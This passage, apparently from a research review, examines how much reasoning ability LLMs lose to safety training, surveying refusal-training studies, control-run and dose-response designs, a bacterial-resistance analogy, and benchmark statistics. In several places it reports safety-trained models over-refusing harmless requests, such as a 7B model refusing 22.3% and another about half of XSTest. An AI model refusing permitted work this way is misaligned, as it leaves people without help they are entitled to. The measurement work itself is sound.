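Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, a method that avoids outside text. They give the model a harmful request with an instruction saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. They collect its reasoning and refusals, discard those that a safety classifier rejects, and train the model to produce the rest without the instruction. The training set also includes the model's normal answers to harmless requests. Like Mou and colleagues, they train with LoRA.

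| Model | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Harmful answers on HarmBench, before | Harmful answers on HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | 77.2 | 38.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.8 | 57.3 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 40.2 |
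| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 27.1 |

No model lost more than a point on average, and four improved. Those improvements don't necessarily show that safety training made the models more capable. Nearly all of Qwen3 8B's gain came from GPQA, where its score rose from 50.7% to 59.7%. The five other safety methods that Lee and colleagues tried on this model, even DirectRefusal, also raised its GPQA score by 7 to 11 points. Either almost any extra training helps this model on GPQA, or its starting score was unusually low.

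Some of the safety gains are also modest. The smallest DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the HarmBench requests, so its improved reasoning is weak evidence of how much capability it would lose if it were made properly safe.

Lee and colleagues then removed the reasoning from the refusals and trained the models again. The DeepSeek 8B model's reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Its safety also got worse, with the average of its harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rising from 19.1% to 33.7%. Keeping the reasoning gave better results on both measures, so the losses from removing it aren't an unavoidable result of making a model safer.

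Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering a safe alternative. The same training run also includes mathematics and coding tasks. When a safety update would lower the reward for reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part, much as the gradient method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does.

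After safety training, average scores on five capability tests rose by 1.5 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fell by 0.7 in a 7-billion one and rose by 0.5 in a 14-billion one. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the 7B model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and the 14B model fell from 67.7% to 64.6% on MMLU. The 7B model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests, up from 4.7%, even though the training included examples meant to prevent this.

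A bigger problem is that Sun and colleagues' results tables compare the finished models with the originals, which never had the extra training in mathematics and coding. If that training alone would have raised a score by two points, an unchanged score hides a two-point loss. Their mathematical definition of the capability lost to a safety update uses the right comparison, which is with an update that trains on reasoning alone.

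### What a control run would add

A control run for DirectRefusal would keep the form of the training but drop the safety content. It might train the model on 1,000 harmless requests, each paired with the same short, fixed reasoning and a brief, harmless reply, for five passes at the same learning rate. If the MATH-500 score collapsed in this run too, the cause would be the short, repetitive text or the heavy training. If it stayed near 90% while the refusal-trained model fell to 49%, the refusals themselves would be the likely cause.

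None of the experiments described so far uses such a run for its main comparison, but a few include something close. Jiang and colleagues held the requests fixed and changed the answers, but the two versions of each model differed greatly in safety. The rewriting experiment kept the meaning roughly the same, so it can estimate how much capability is lost to unfamiliar wording, but not how much is lost to learning to refuse.

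Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on its own answers without telling it to refuse, keeping only requests for which all five answers were safe. The model's combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusal was 21.3%, close to the 19.6% before training. This model is close to a control for ThinkSafe because it was trained on its own words but became no safer. It is an imperfect control because the filter favours requests that the model already handled well.

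*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a properly controlled experiment on the opposite problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe. The experiment trained one copy of a model on human-written answers to harmless questions and another on the model's own answers to the same questions. The copy trained on the model's own answers was much less harmful. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same in both runs, so new content or an unfamiliar format must have caused most of the loss of safety. A similar pair of runs could test how safety training affects reasoning.

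A fair comparison needs refusal data and control data that are similar in form. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning can misalign a model, some copies of a model were trained to refuse and others to give ordinary answers. The ordinary data had 1,000 distinct answers, while the two refusal datasets had 1 and 154, so a difference between the resulting models could come from the variety of the text rather than from refusal. The paper proposes writing a different refusal for every request. For DirectRefusal, researchers could instead make the harmless control data equally repetitive.

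The same paper warns that a model that refuses everything would pass all of its safety tests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes the reverse error in a small Qwen model, which learned to answer multiple-choice science questions and then gave single-letter replies to harmful requests as well. A widely used safety classifier labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Badly damaged models can therefore look very safe or very dangerous, and researchers need to read some of the outputs before they trust a safety score.

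### Varying the amount of safety training

Testing a model only before and after training can't show whether the loss came early or late, or whether less training would have been enough. Researchers can find out with a dose-response series, in which they train several copies of the model on different amounts of data and test each one.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of this kind, mainly using the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. The researchers first taught the model to follow instructions and used the result as their starting point. This avoids the problem in Bai and colleagues' comparison, where gains from instruction training could hide losses from harmlessness training. The model then generated 32 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. They repeated this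 process for up to ten rounds.

As training went on, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. A researcher who tested only common sense, and only early in training, could have reported that alignment improved capability.

Lin and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the loss. They varied the strength of each method and plotted capability against reward to show how much capability each one keeps at a given reward. The best simple method was to average the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF. A refined version improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model that others had already aligned. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. At least some of the original loss was therefore avoidable. However, the reward covers both helpfulness and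 harmlessness, so these curves can't isolate the capability lost by training a model to refuse.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests refusal training with different numbers of DirectRefusal examples. Most of the safety gain came from the first few examples, while much of the damage to reasoning came later. Ten examples cut harmful answers on BeaverTails from 55.1% to 5.7%, and 1,000 cut them to 1.2%. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. Even the model trained on ten examples refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

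Repeat runs would also be valuable, because results that should agree sometimes don't. A second series in the same paper varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. With none rewritten, the condition seems to be the same as at the end of the first series, yet accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 16.4% in the first series. In the same paper, s1.1-32B's MATH-500 score fell by 18 points after training on DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues had found a drop of 43 points with the same learning rate and number of passes.

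A fuller experiment would pair each amount of safety data with a control run of the same size and repeat each pair several times. The scores below are invented.

| Training examples | Safety run | Control run | Loss due to safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 76 | 77 | 1 |
| 300 | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 66 | 6 |

A before-and-after test with 1,000 examples would show a loss of 20 points, but the control run loses 14 of those points without any safety content. The control can also reveal a loss that the before-and-after test misses. If the control run had risen to 85 while the safety run stayed at 80, the before-and-after test would show no change despite a loss of five points relative to the control.

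Canale's definition requires comparing methods at a fixed safety target. To do this, researchers would run such a series for each method and compare capability at the smallest dose that reaches the target.

Huang and colleagues' results show why this is needed. SafeChain seems to do far less damage than DirectRefusal, with an average loss of 7 points instead of 31. But s1.1-32B still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time after SafeChain, compared with 0.8% after DirectRefusal. Judging by the smaller s1.1-7B, a handful of direct refusals might be enough to get down to 30.8%, and might do little damage. We therefore can't conclude that long, reasoned refusals are the less damaging way to make a model safe.

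The choice of test can also change the result. With their original wording, the STAR-1 and R1-ACT datasets both produced models that averaged 98.4% safe answers on three tests, but on BeaverTails those models gave harmful answers to 17.1% and 40.0% of requests, respectively. Safety also doesn't always rise steadily with the amount of training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, models undergoing ordinary fine-tuning generally became less safe in the first two passes through the data and then partly recovered. An experiment that tests only two or three amounts of training could easily miss such a pattern.

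### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and added safety training in a short final step. Developers of the most capable models needn't work this way. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how DeepSeek built its R1 model. They quote DeepSeek's report that its last stage aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Training for safety and reasoning together could prevent much of the damage seen after training on 1,000 refusals, or it could hide a loss that a control run would reveal.

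The s1.1 models may also lose their reasoning ability unusually easily. They learned to reason from only about a thousand worked examples, so it isn't very surprising that training on a thousand examples of something else could undo what they learned. A frontier model's reasoning comes from far more training and may be harder to disrupt.

On the other hand, safety may have been unusually easy to achieve in some of these experiments. Both s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B began as a Qwen chat model that gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the BeaverTails requests, so there was safe behaviour to recover. Ten examples can restore refusals in s1.1-7B, which also suggests that it had safe behaviour to recover. For these models, the experiments mostly measure how much capability is lost by restoring safe behaviour that reasoning training had weakened. That loss could be much smaller than the loss from teaching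 safe behaviour in the first place. The argument applies less clearly to the DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which began as raw models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe relies on safety knowledge from earlier training and might not work on a model that has had none. A developer that wants its model to withstand months of determined attacks will also need more than a high score on StrongREJECT.

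There is little evidence on how model size affects capability loss. In Lee and colleagues' runs with DirectRefusal, the smallest Qwen3 model lost 4.3 points of reasoning accuracy, the next two lost 0.9 and 0.2, and the largest gained 1.9. But the gain came from the same GPQA jump that every method produced, and the larger models were safer to begin with, so training had less to change. In the experiment closest to frontier scale, Sun and colleagues trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But one knowledge test on one model, with reasoning practice mixed into the training, is weak evidence of how its other abilities changed.

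Text that is unfamiliar to the model can do more damage than the refusals it contains. This finding is the most likely to carry over to other models, because it appeared with several datasets and in more than one model family. A developer that has its own model write the safety data may avoid most of that damage. The size of the losses is much less likely to carry over, so neither the 31-point drop in s1.1-32B nor the 3-point gain in Qwen3 4B predicts how safety training would affect a frontier model's capabilities.

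## Long-run selection and training that repairs the loss

Developers of the most capable models train them for mathematics, coding and other abilities as well as safety. This additional training can make up for a loss caused by safety training so well that the finished model shows no sign of it. Something similar happens in bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, and microbiologists have experiments that can distinguish a repaired loss from no loss at all.

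### What resistance costs a bacterium

The antibiotic streptomycin attacks the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Some mutations alter the ribosome so that the drug works less well, but the altered ribosome also builds proteins more slowly. These mutations help bacteria when streptomycin is present but can slow their growth when it isn't.

To measure this cost, microbiologists grow resistant and sensitive bacteria that are otherwise genetically identical together without the antibiotic, and count both types at the start and end. *The cost of antibiotic resistance depends on evolutionary history in Escherichia coli* (Angst and Hall, 2013) used a rival strain that forms red colonies on a special plate, which made the two types easy to count. A relative fitness of 1 means the resistant strain grows as fast as its rival, and a lower value means it grows more slowly.

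Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled such measurements for 179 mutations from 24 studies, covering eight species and 16 antibiotics. The average fitness was 0.88. A strain with that fitness that starts as half of a mixture doubles only 8.8 times while its rival doubles ten times, which reduces its share to about 30%. Some mutations did not measurably reduce fitness. Mutations that gave stronger resistance tended to reduce it more, although the strength of resistance explained only 23% of the variation in fitness.

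Timing how fast each strain grows by itself is a simpler test than competition, but it can give a different answer. For 35 mutations with both measurements, Melnyk and colleagues found no correlation between doubling time and success in competition. A researcher who had only timed growth could have missed many losses of fitness.

### How bacteria make up for the cost

Lenski's review *Bacterial evolution and the cost of antibiotic resistance* (1998) describes an experiment by Schrag and Perrot in which streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* evolved without the drug for fewer than 200 generations. The bacteria kept about the same level of resistance, although losing it could have restored their fitness. They acquired compensatory mutations in other genes, which brought protein building back almost to its normal speed and reversed much of the fitness loss caused by resistance.

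Schrag and colleagues then made the repaired bacteria sensitive again. The resistant bacteria outcompeted these newly sensitive ones, even without streptomycin. Compensatory mutations are often harmful in a bacterium that lacks the resistance mutation they compensate for. Sensitive bacteria with neither kind of mutation were still the fittest, so the original resistance mutation had reduced fitness. Someone who compared only the other two strains would have wrongly concluded that resistance was an advantage.

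The same mistake is possible with language models. A researcher might remove refusals from a finished model, find that its scores don't rise, and conclude that safety training didn't reduce its capability. But later training may have adapted the model to its safety training, so the right comparison starts from a copy saved before safety training.

A cost can also persist while something else outweighs it. Bouma and Lenski gave *E. coli* a plasmid, a small ring of extra DNA, with genes for resistance to chloramphenicol and tetracycline. At first, bacteria without the plasmid outcompeted bacteria with it. The experimenters then grew the plasmid-carrying bacteria for 500 generations, adding chloramphenicol so that any cells that lost the plasmid couldn't take over. By the end, the bacteria did better with the plasmid than without it, even when there was no antibiotic.

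Lenski and colleagues later tested plasmids that lacked one resistance gene or the other. Chloramphenicol resistance still reduced the evolved bacteria's fitness, but tetracycline resistance had come to increase it by more, for reasons nobody fully understood. Testing the whole plasmid would have shown only the net benefit.

Evolved bacteria may also do better simply because they have adapted to the laboratory. To account for this, Angst and Hall grew three rifampicin-resistant lines and three sensitive lines for about 200 generations in the same antibiotic-free broth. Two of the resistant lines started out less fit than the sensitive bacteria, and one started out fitter. By the end, the two groups had similar average fitness. This suggests real repair, since the sensitive lines had also had time to adapt. But with only three lines in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a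 modest remaining loss of fitness.

Bacteria sometimes reduce the cost of resistance by losing some of the resistance. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* followed *E. coli* with several resistance mutations each and found that resistance often declined within 480 antibiotic-free generations. The original mutations can remain while new ones lower both the cost and the resistance. *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* reports an experiment in which the antibiotic stayed in the broth, so the bacteria had to remain resistant. Most of the strains still recovered some or all of their growth within 100 generations. If a developer repairs a model's capabilities without continuing to train and test for safety, the model may lose some of its safety, as the bacteria in the first experiment lost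 resistance.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

InstructGPT is an early example of repair during training. As Ouyang and colleagues describe it, each update in the reinforcement learning stage combined two changes. One made the model's answers score higher with the reward model, and the other made the model better at predicting text from GPT-3's original pretraining data. Training maximised

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text),

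with β set to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The developers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, or about two million in all.

Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage that reinforcement learning had caused and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. People liked its answers about equally with and without the pretraining data.

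As an alternative to the pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default failed to restore reading comprehension, and the reward fell sharply.

The mix also had a less obvious drawback. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA after the model saw a few sample questions and answers.

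| Model size | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning only | With pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

Pretraining text contains many popular misconceptions, which is probably why more of it made the models less truthful. The largest model kept most of its improvement in truthfulness, but the smallest lost all of it. Honesty is one of the aims of safety training, so these models resemble the bacteria that recovered by giving up some of their resistance. Reporting only reading comprehension would have made the repair look better than it was.

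### Mixing reasoning data with safety data

Developers of reasoning models can try the same remedy by adding worked solutions to the safety data. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* when they compared SafeChain, the dataset of long, reasoned answers, with their own method. The table gives their results, in percentages, for three DeepSeek models and OpenThinker-7B. The last two columns show harmful answers on JailbreakBench.

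| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 92 | 71 | 83 | 70 | 45 | 8 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 88 | 63 | 81 | 66 | 33 | 27 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 94 | 81 | 85 | 75 | 23 | 7 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 93 | 79 | 78 | 69 | 43 | 9 |

Li and colleagues say that accuracy fell by approximately 20% despite the added reasoning data. That is right for GSM8K, where average accuracy fell from about 92% to 74%, a loss of a fifth of the starting score. On MATH-500, the average fell by 12 points, or 14% of the starting score.

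These results don't show that mixing fails. The paper calls the added data s1K in one place and LIMO in another, but both contain only about a thousand worked solutions, compared with tens of thousands of safety examples. InstructGPT's developers used a much higher ratio of repair data to alignment data. Li and colleagues also don't report a run with SafeChain alone, so the reasoning data may have prevented an even larger loss.

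The losses of 13 and 15 points in Li and colleagues' models are also hard to reconcile with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose versions of the same 7B and 8B models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 after SafeChain training without extra reasoning data. The difference more likely comes from how the two teams trained and tested the models than from the extra worked solutions, which are unlikely to have made the models worse at mathematics. Li and colleagues used LoRA, for example, and had less reason to look for the best settings for a rival method.

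In their own method, SafeReAct, they first disable the parts of the model most active in reasoning, which makes it refuse harmful requests more often. They then train the full model so that its internal representations of harmful requests resemble those of the version with those parts disabled. They also use reasoning data from LIMO, but to train the model to keep its original representations of the problems rather than to practice solving them.

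None of the four models lost more than two points on either mathematics test, and harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 1% or less. The training aims to preserve the original representations rather than teach more mathematics, so newly learned skill is less likely to be hiding a loss. But the exact size of the loss is uncertain. In the 7B DeepSeek model, GSM8K accuracy ranged from 86% to 91% across four settings of training strength, and the main results use the setting that scored 91%.

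### Three explanations for the same gain

Suppose a developer adds a safety step and extra mathematics training to a model that scores 70, and the released model scores 72. The developer can truthfully report a gain of 2 points. The table gives three invented histories that would each produce this result.

| What happened | Original model | Safety step only | Mathematics training only | Both, as released |
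|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss never occurred | 70 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Mathematics training repaired the loss | 70 | 67 | 72 | 72 |
| Other gains covered the loss | 70 | 67 | 75 | 72 |

Two different histories could leave a model with a score two points higher after safety training followed by mathematics training. In the first, safety training did no damage and the mathematics training added two points. In the second, safety training lowered the score by three points and the mathematics training then raised it by five. The same mathematics training would have raised the original model's score by only two points, because much of its effect on the safety-trained model was to restore a skill that the original still had.

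When other gains mask the loss, the safety step again lowers the score by 3 points and mathematics training again raises it by 5, but the original model would have gained those 5 points too. Suppose the score is the average of a mathematics test and a medical test, and the original model scores 70 on both. Safety training makes the model too cautious about medicine, so its medical score falls to 64. Mathematics training then raises its mathematics score to 80. The average is now 72, but the model is 6 points worse on the medical test. Without the safety step, it would have scored 80 and 70, averaging 75.

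To find this hidden loss, the developer can give the same mathematics training to a copy of the model that has not had safety training. If the copy scores 75 and the released model scores 72, safety training has lowered the score by 3 points. If both score 72, the loss either never occurred or has been repaired, and the developer can find out which by testing a model that had the safety training but not the mathematics training.

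All four versions need safety tests as well. If the mathematics training made the model comply with harmful requests again, its capability may have recovered only because the safety training had worn off.

### Comparing equal total budgets

Giving the same added training to two copies of a model, one with the safety step and one without, measures the step's effect on capability. It doesn't measure the capability lost under a fixed compute budget, because the copy without the safety step has used less compute, and repairing the safety-trained copy can take compute that the other didn't need.

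Suppose the safety step takes 20 units of compute and the mathematics training takes 100. In the repair case, suppose the copy without the safety step reaches 72 after 40 units of mathematics training and then stops improving. Both models finish at 72, so the matched comparison shows no capability loss. But the developer could have skipped the safety step, stopped mathematics training after 40 units, and used the 80 units saved for coding.

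To compare the models at equal total budget, the developer would give all 120 units to the copy without the safety step and divide them in whatever way worked best. The difference between the two finished models would then include both the remaining damage and the effect of spending compute to repair the rest. This difference would also depend on how well the developer used the spare compute, so a careful study would report the matched comparison too. The same reasoning applies to data and staff time, which are harder to measure in a single unit.

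### Studies that come close

Angst and Hall measured resistant and sensitive bacteria both before and after the extra generations, so they had all four groups in the table. Published studies of language models often have fewer of these groups.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the original GPT-3, a model with reinforcement learning only, and a model with reinforcement learning and extra pretraining, but their baselines didn't include GPT-3 with the extra pretraining only. The extra pretraining alone would probably have changed GPT-3's scores little, because the whole final training run was tiny next to GPT-3's original pretraining, and the added text came from data that GPT-3 had already trained on. The remaining losses on DROP, SQuAD and translation are therefore probably real, though they come from training the model to follow instructions rather than to refuse.

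Li and colleagues compared the original models with models trained on SafeChain and reasoning data together, so their study and Sun and colleagues' tests of SAVeR² both lack the same control. Its absence matters more in these two studies than for InstructGPT, because the added tasks gave the models practice in the abilities the researchers tested.

Bai and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of harmlessness training when they had workers compare helpfulness-only models with models also trained for harmlessness, since both kinds had helpfulness training. Their benchmark comparison lacked this control because it used raw models, which had no helpfulness training.

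### If the repair is cheap

If a developer can repair a capability loss with little compute, the loss matters little for the ability that was repaired. When matched runs end with equal performance and the repair took 1% of the budget, customers lose almost nothing. Ouyang and colleagues call their results good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique", and the small amount of compute involved supports that description.

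However, a repair that works in one setting may not work as well in another. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* (MacLean and Vogwill, 2014) describes a study of *Salmonella* resistant to another antibiotic, fusidic acid. The compensatory mutations always restored fitness better in the laboratory than in mice, even when they had evolved in mice. MacLean and Vogwill also collected 13 studies of bacteria from patients, and in 12 of them the resistant bacteria were less fit on average than the sensitive ones. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because those bacteria differed in more than their resistance, but it still suggests that laboratory studies can make repair look more complete than it is. Similarly, a model could regain its score on a mathematics benchmark but remain worse at the less tidy problems people bring to it.

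Livestock breeders have spent decades repairing the side effects of selecting for production, and they now select for several of the health and fertility traits that suffered. Production has kept rising. Dairy cows' annual milk yield has increased by about 140 kg every year since the 1970s, and most selection experiments lasting more than 30 generations have found no limit to gains in traits such as growth and egg production. According to Douhard and colleagues, it is unclear whether the broader selection is enough to offset the damage or to prevent new problems, such as abnormal breast meat in fast-growing chickens. Breeders can select only for traits they measure, and a developer that adds training data whenever a benchmark score drops can likewise repair only the losses its benchmarks detect.

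Repairing the capability loss may also take more training when the safety target is stricter. Stronger antibiotic resistance tends to reduce bacterial fitness more, and a model that has to withstand determined attacks could likewise lose more capability. An easy repair after light refusal training would then be a poor guide to how much repair a stricter safety target would require.

Under competition, it matters how much of the loss remains after repair. MacLean and Vogwill use a simple model of what happens after antibiotic treatment ends. If 1% of the surviving bacteria are sensitive and resistance reduces fitness by 20%, their formula implies that the resistant bacteria will fall to half the population in about 21 generations. If repair has cut the fitness loss to 1%, this takes about 460 generations. A small remaining loss should likewise put a careful AI developer under less pressure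 than a large one, although customers don't switch between developers by any such formula.

Offsetting a loss with other gains doesn't reduce this pressure, because competitors can use the same training. In the invented example, the careful developer's release scores 72, two points more than its previous model. A rival that starts from that previous model, adds the same mathematics training and skips the safety step scores 75.

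## What capability tests fail to register

A controlled experiment still depends on the test that the researcher gives to both models. If the test has too few questions, chance can move the scores by more than the capability loss does. If it measures the wrong abilities, more questions of the same kind won't reveal the loss.

### How far two scores differ by chance

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model would answer 60% of all such questions correctly. Its score on these particular 198 could be higher or lower, depending on which questions the test contains and on luck in the model's answers. The standard error is the typical size of this gap. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

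√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is 3.5 percentage points.

To compare two models, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the scores are independent, this is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²),

or 4.9 points for two models at 60%. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so two equally capable models could easily differ by up to about 10 points. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if it lies outside that range.

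A true loss of 10 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would often make the measured loss a little smaller. The minimum detectable effect is conventionally the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which is nearly 14 points on GPQA Diamond. If safety training lowered a model's accuracy by 5 points, this comparison would detect the loss only 17% of the time.

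These formulas are routine in other sciences. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies them to language models and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

### Pairing the answers

When both models answer the same questions, treating their scores as independent wastes information. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels in the subtraction. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately

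√(d/n).

Two unrelated models with 60% accuracy would disagree in this way on 48% of questions, which again gives 4.9 points. A model and its safety-trained copy should disagree less often. The table shows how much this lowers the figure on 198 questions.

| Questions that only one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
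| 48% | 4.9 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out randomness in the model's answers. Assuming certain variances, Miller calculates that asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited repetition would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the test would still contain just 198 questions.

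Pairing and averaging work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this with HumanEval, which has 164 questions. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without either remedy. Using one remedy lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The gain can be larger still when two models share a starting point, as they do in a test of safety training. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same saved copy, using the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks added only about a sixth as much noise as random variation in the models' answers. Averaging over five successive saved copies made a doubtful difference between the runs clear, raising it from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

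Some tests are less precise than their question counts suggest. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Chance also affects training. A claim about a safety method covers every model the method might produce, but the standard errors above describe only the models the researcher tested. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows the effect of chance on compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Singh applied two compression methods to the same models several times, changing only the random sample of text used for calibration. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample reversed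 which method scored higher. A researcher who trains one safety-trained model and one control can't separate the effect of safety training from this kind of chance variation.

Standard errors also don't account for scoring mistakes. In a small side experiment, Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% even though the text was the same. If safety training changes how a model formats its answers, a scoring rule can easily make that change look like a loss of capability.

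### The SafeChain losses, counted in questions

Huang and colleagues reported that s1.1-32B did worse on all three capability tests after training on SafeChain. The strength of the evidence is easier to judge when the percentages are converted into numbers of questions. The last column treats the two scores on each test as independent.

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Loss in points | Standard error | Chance of a difference this large if nothing changed |
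|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 41% |
| GPQA | 116 of 198 | 102 of 198 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 16% |
| MATH-500 | 458 of 500 | 437 of 500 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3% |

The 10-point drop on AIME is the largest loss on any of the tests, but it is the weakest evidence and almost useless by itself because it amounts to three problems. Even if those were the only three whose results changed, chance alone would move all three in the same direction one time in four.

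The published GPQA totals don't show whether the model's net loss of 14 questions is statistically significant, but pairing the results by question probably would. If the model newly failed 24 questions and newly solved 10, the loss would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. If it newly failed 37 and newly solved 23, the p-value would be about 0.09.

The loss of 21 questions on MATH-500 is probably real. Comparing the two versions of the model question by question would strengthen this result unless they failed on almost entirely different questions, which is unlikely.

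All three scores fell, which is some evidence of a real loss. Across all 728 questions, the model's correct answers fell from 586 to 548, a loss of 5.2 points that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues report a larger average loss of 7.1 points, but this is less convincing because their average gives 30 AIME problems the same weight as 500 MATH-500 problems. AIME therefore contributes 84% of the uncertainty, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 16.

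SafeChain training probably did make this model worse at reasoning, but the size of the loss is too uncertain to report to a decimal place. The other results also need to be checked against chance. DeepSeek-32B's 1-point loss on GPQA after SafeChain was a difference of two questions, which is no evidence of a real loss. s1.1-32B's loss after DirectRefusal was 46 questions, far more than chance would explain.

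### Showing that a loss is small

A finding of "no significant difference" after safety training means only that the measured difference could be due to chance. If training truly lowered the score by 5 points, an unpaired comparison on GPQA Diamond would still find no significant difference 83% of the time. Smaller tests make this result more likely, so a developer that hopes to report no loss of capability has no reason to use a better test.

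An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that two models differ by at least a chosen margin until the data rule that out. The researcher sets the margin first, as the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then draws an interval of 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured difference. The models count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is a 90% interval because the procedure combines two tests with a 5% error rate each, one to rule out a loss beyond the margin and one to rule out a gain beyond it.

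The table applies a margin of 2 points to four invented results. A negative loss is a gain.

| Questions | Newly failed | Newly solved | Measured loss | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 33 | 27 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 73 | 67 | 0.6 | −1.3 to 2.5 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 340 | 260 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

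On 198 questions, the models fail the test despite identical scores, because the data can't rule out a loss of 2.6 points. On 1,000 questions, a loss of 0.6 points passes if 60 results changed but fails if 140 did. On 10,000 questions, the loss is clearly both real and small, but an ordinary significance test would show only that safety training had reduced capability.

The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, when there is truly no difference, is

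d × (2.93/m)²,

where m is the margin as a fraction, so 0.02 for 2 points. Singh measured how often compressed models disagree with their originals on public benchmarks. The median was about 5% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU, which means a researcher would need roughly 1,040 GPQA questions or 3,000 MMLU questions. Singh's own figures are 749 and 2,164, but those give only a 60% chance, because the calculation overlooks that both one-sided tests have to succeed. If the true loss is 1 point, the requirement for GPQA rises to about 3,000. Halving the margin multiplies it by four.

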